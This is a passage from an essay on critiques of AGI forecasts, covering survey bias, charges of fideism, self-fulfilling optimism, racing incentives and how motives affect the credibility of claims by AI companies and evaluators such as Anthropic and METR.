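In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini reply that many of those experts had probably absorbed Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas. On this view, the surveys reproduce those ideas and give them "an air of scientific credibility".

Müller and Bostrom's survey may have over-represented people who take AGI seriously. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the two had organised, and the response rate was 31%. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that someone who thinks AGI is a silly topic is less likely to attend such a conference or answer such a survey.

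Differences in who replies to a survey could have a large effect on its results. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly divided over whether human-level AI will arrive by 2050. If 40% of those who expect it reply and only 20% of the others do, the survey gets 200 answers from the first group and 100 from the second. Two-thirds of respondents would then expect human-level AI by 2050, compared with half of all the researchers.

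The later surveys by Grace and her co-authors avoided part of this problem by inviting people who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever their interest in AGI. Respondents to the first of these surveys, in 2016, gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2061, while Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given even odds by a date between 2040 and 2050. An overly enthusiastic earlier sample could explain the difference, but the 2016 survey's stricter standard for human-level AI could explain it just as well.

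The experts in the 2022 tournament and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 predicted AI's achievements too late. If inherited enthusiasm had distorted their answers, they would probably have predicted them too early. This counts against the idea that the surveys mainly reflect old hopes, but it doesn't show that the experts' dates for human-level AI are also too late.

Forecasts based on measured trends depend less on the forecaster's beliefs. A sceptic who repeated METR's time-horizon measurements should get about the same doubling time. But anyone who uses the trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive has to assume that it will continue and that software tasks are a good guide to other work. Views about history and technology can influence both assumptions, so Fisher and Severini's claim applies much better to them than to the measurement.

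### The charge of faith

Some critics compare confidence about AI to religion. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, comes from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) calls similar beliefs "techno-supernaturalism" and compares the promised life as software to heaven.

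Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets' orbits partly for religious reasons, and his laws still describe those orbits well. Many of the religious parallels also concern immortality, which human-level AI doesn't require.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make a more serious charge, because it is about evidence rather than origins. Fideism means believing something without evidence, or even against it. With Paul Bello, they developed the argument in a 2012 chapter with the same title. They consider beliefs about events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time, and distinguish three standards for holding them:

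- **Rationalism** requires a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- **Empiricism** requires someone to have perceived the thing directly.
- **Fideism** allows belief even if every argument for it has a premise that is no more likely than not.

They then examine an argument, taken from Chalmers and the mathematician I. J. Good, that there will be human-level AI, that this will lead to AI above human level, and that this will lead to superintelligence. They look for a reason to believe that all this will happen within a century.

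Only the first premise concerns human-level AI. Bringsjord and his co-authors said it isn't certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They also argued that experience counted against it. In 2012 a bright toddler was far better at conversation than any machine, and no computer could reliably turn a mathematical description into a program, even for beginners' exercises. They judged that the premise was not even probable, though they admitted that this part of their case "isn't much of an argument". They also objected that nobody had explained what a superhuman machine's extra intelligence would consist of. They concluded that believers are fideists, but stressed that this doesn't mean the belief is false.

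"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" uses a standard of rationalism under which evidence of progress counts, because it can make a premise probable. In 2012, machines' failure at conversation and programming was fair evidence against the argument's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. AI systems now do both well, and anyone who accepted the earlier failure as evidence against the premise should accept this change as evidence for it. In a reply printed with the chapter, Vinge wrote that the programming test sounded achievable even with the computers of the time. He suggested considering several scenarios for the future and watching for signs of which one was coming true.

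The standard is also too lenient in one way, because an argument can have probable premises and an improbable conclusion. Suppose that the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, and that each later one has a 70% chance if those before it are true. The chance that all three are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

The charge of fideism doesn't apply to someone who gives superintelligence a 34% chance on this basis. It applies much better to people whose certainty doesn't follow from a measured trend. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be surer that the Singularity would come than of how it would come, and that Altman has called progress "unstoppable".

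### The irrationality critique

In his defence of techno-optimism, Danaher considers an objection that applies equally to predictions about AI, which he calls the irrationality critique. Its supporters say that nobody can know how technology will develop, so optimism reflects the optimist's character and is a poor guide to the future. One of them, Michael Keary, points out that people who model climate change often assume steady technological progress, although past progress came in bursts and often depended on luck.

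Danaher considers this the most significant objection to techno-optimism and "in a sense, unassailable". He thinks people can make plausible predictions a few years ahead but doubts longer-term ones.

One of his replies is that the same uncertainty undermines pessimism. If nobody can predict technology a century ahead, nobody can be confident that human-level AI is more than a century away, as Ryan Calo was in 2018. This is a good reply to confident sceptics, but it doesn't make the two sides equally likely to be right. A forecaster who is very unsure when human-level AI will arrive should still give any single year a low probability, because the probability is spread over many possible years.

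### Can belief make itself true?

Danaher's other reply is that optimism can help bring about what optimists predict. He cites studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, possibly because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves. He extends the idea to societies, arguing that people who believe they can use technology to improve the world are more likely to build the institutions they need to do so. He stresses that they have to act on this belief rather than sit back and expect a good future.

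This also answers the critic Alexander Wilson, who argues that technological optimists must secretly think future events act backward in time to reward them for their attitude. In Danaher's account, people first believe, then make an effort, and that effort affects the result.

The medical studies provide limited support for this. Patients with milder illness have more reason to be hopeful, so good health may explain some of the hope. One patient's recovery is also very different from thousands of engineers working on an unsolved problem. But the same mechanism is plausible for AI, since confident founders start companies, confident investors pay for computers, and students choose to study a field they think is promising.

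Danaher's reply gives people who want human-level AI a reason to work on it even if they don't believe they will succeed. A project that costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of earning $50 billion has an expected return of $5 billion, so it may be worth trying even though it will probably fail.

The reply also describes how belief could affect the outcome by increasing effort. Greater effort can raise the probability of human-level AI without making an early date likely. Suppose that human-level AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and that widespread confidence attracts enough money and talent to double this to 2%. The chance that it arrives within ten years rises from 9.6% to 18.3%, which is still unlikely. If the task is impossible with the methods people have, belief doesn't raise the probability at all. Alchemists tried confidently for centuries to make gold, but they failed because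 no chemical process can do it.

One might think that a forecast that influences events can't be wrong, but it can. Suppose that human-level AI would have a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody expected it, and that publishing a forecast f raises investment enough to change the probability to

P = 0.10 + 0.5 × f

Even if belief affects the outcome, forecasters can't choose any number they like and still be accurate. Suppose the true probability is 10% plus half the published forecast. Publishing 90% raises the true probability to 55%, so the forecast is still much too high. Only a forecast of 20% equals the probability it produces, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

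### Racing towards an expected outcome

Belief in human-level AI can also speed up its development through competition, as Vinge expected. Fisher and Severini go further and argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Game theory shows how this could happen. Suppose that two companies each decide whether to race or hold back, and each values the possible results like this:

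| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 8 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both hold back. But suppose one of them thinks the other will race with probability r. Holding back is worth 10 − 10r on average and racing is worth 8 − 4r, so racing is better whenever r is above one-third. A company that is sure its rival will race should race too, although it would prefer that neither did.

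The belief can motivate a project even if it is false. Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb helped drive the American project during the Second World War, though Germany never came close to building one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. A company with these preferences would ask for a joint slowdown, since holding back alone gives it the worst result in the table.

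A race between companies can bring human-level AI closer, but its effects appear in spending, hiring and the computation used in training. A forecaster who has already extended those trends shouldn't move the date earlier again because of the race.

### Interests on both sides

AI companies need investors, and investors pay more for a company that they expect to change the world, so the companies' leaders have a reason to predict rapid progress. Marc Andreessen says that chief executives who warn about AI's dangers may want regulation that protects them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI himself, so he also has an interest in how governments regulate it.

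Companies can also have reasons to play down their progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of two is part of the threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

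This case doesn't prove that Anthropic had a bad motive. The public statement agreed with the company's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Three months later, in a document for prospective shareholders, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of progress it expected. It is hard to predict in which direction a company's interests will affect its statements, since investors, regulators and competitors give it different incentives.

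Critics have interests too, though more often in reputation than in money. When Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that human minds might exceed ordinary computers, they cited two earlier works he had co-written in support. A scholar who has defended a position for years has something to lose by giving it up. Modis, who objects to Kurzweil's exponential curves, has said that he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history. That experience may give him a stake in S-curves, but it is also a good reason to listen to him about them. Bringsjord accepted that machines would get much better despite having a position to defend, and had conceded as early as 1992 that one would pass the Turing test.

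### When a motive matters

Showing that someone has a motive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. If Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would benefit, but outsiders could still check whether the proof was correct. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith have a book to sell, but that doesn't weaken their argument about complex systems, because readers can examine its premises for themselves.

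A motive matters when people have to take someone's word for something. How much it matters depends on how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose that a listener gives even odds that a new model can complete month-long software projects, then hears someone say that it can:

| Who says so | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Listener's new probability |
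|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, while raising money | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| An evaluator with nothing to gain | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| A competitor that would rather deny it | 60% | 5% | 92% |

These numbers are invented. The developer's claim barely changes the listener's mind, because the developer would probably have made it whether or not it was true. The competitor's admission is much stronger evidence because it goes against the competitor's interests.

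A developer's claims would be more credible if the developer had a good record or faced a penalty for lying. A record can also show how to correct for a source's bias instead of ignoring the source. For example, Todd found that AI company leaders' predictions tend to come true late, so a listener can allow up to three times as long as the leaders do, although the next prediction may be about something harder.

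People can mislead others without a motive. For a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used AI models. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. The programmers who misjudged their own speed in METR's 2025 trial had no obvious reason to exaggerate either.

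METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence than the company's word, but outsiders can't fully check it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, rather than about twice.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and said its redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether its own conclusions depended on that evidence, but not what the evidence was. Much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, so another evaluator might have interpreted it differently. Competition can therefore speed up AI progress while also making it harder for outsiders to measure.

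METR's time horizons are easier to check because METR has published data on how its agents performed. ErnestScribbler and Fithian could both look for weaknesses in the time horizons without having to decide whether to trust METR.
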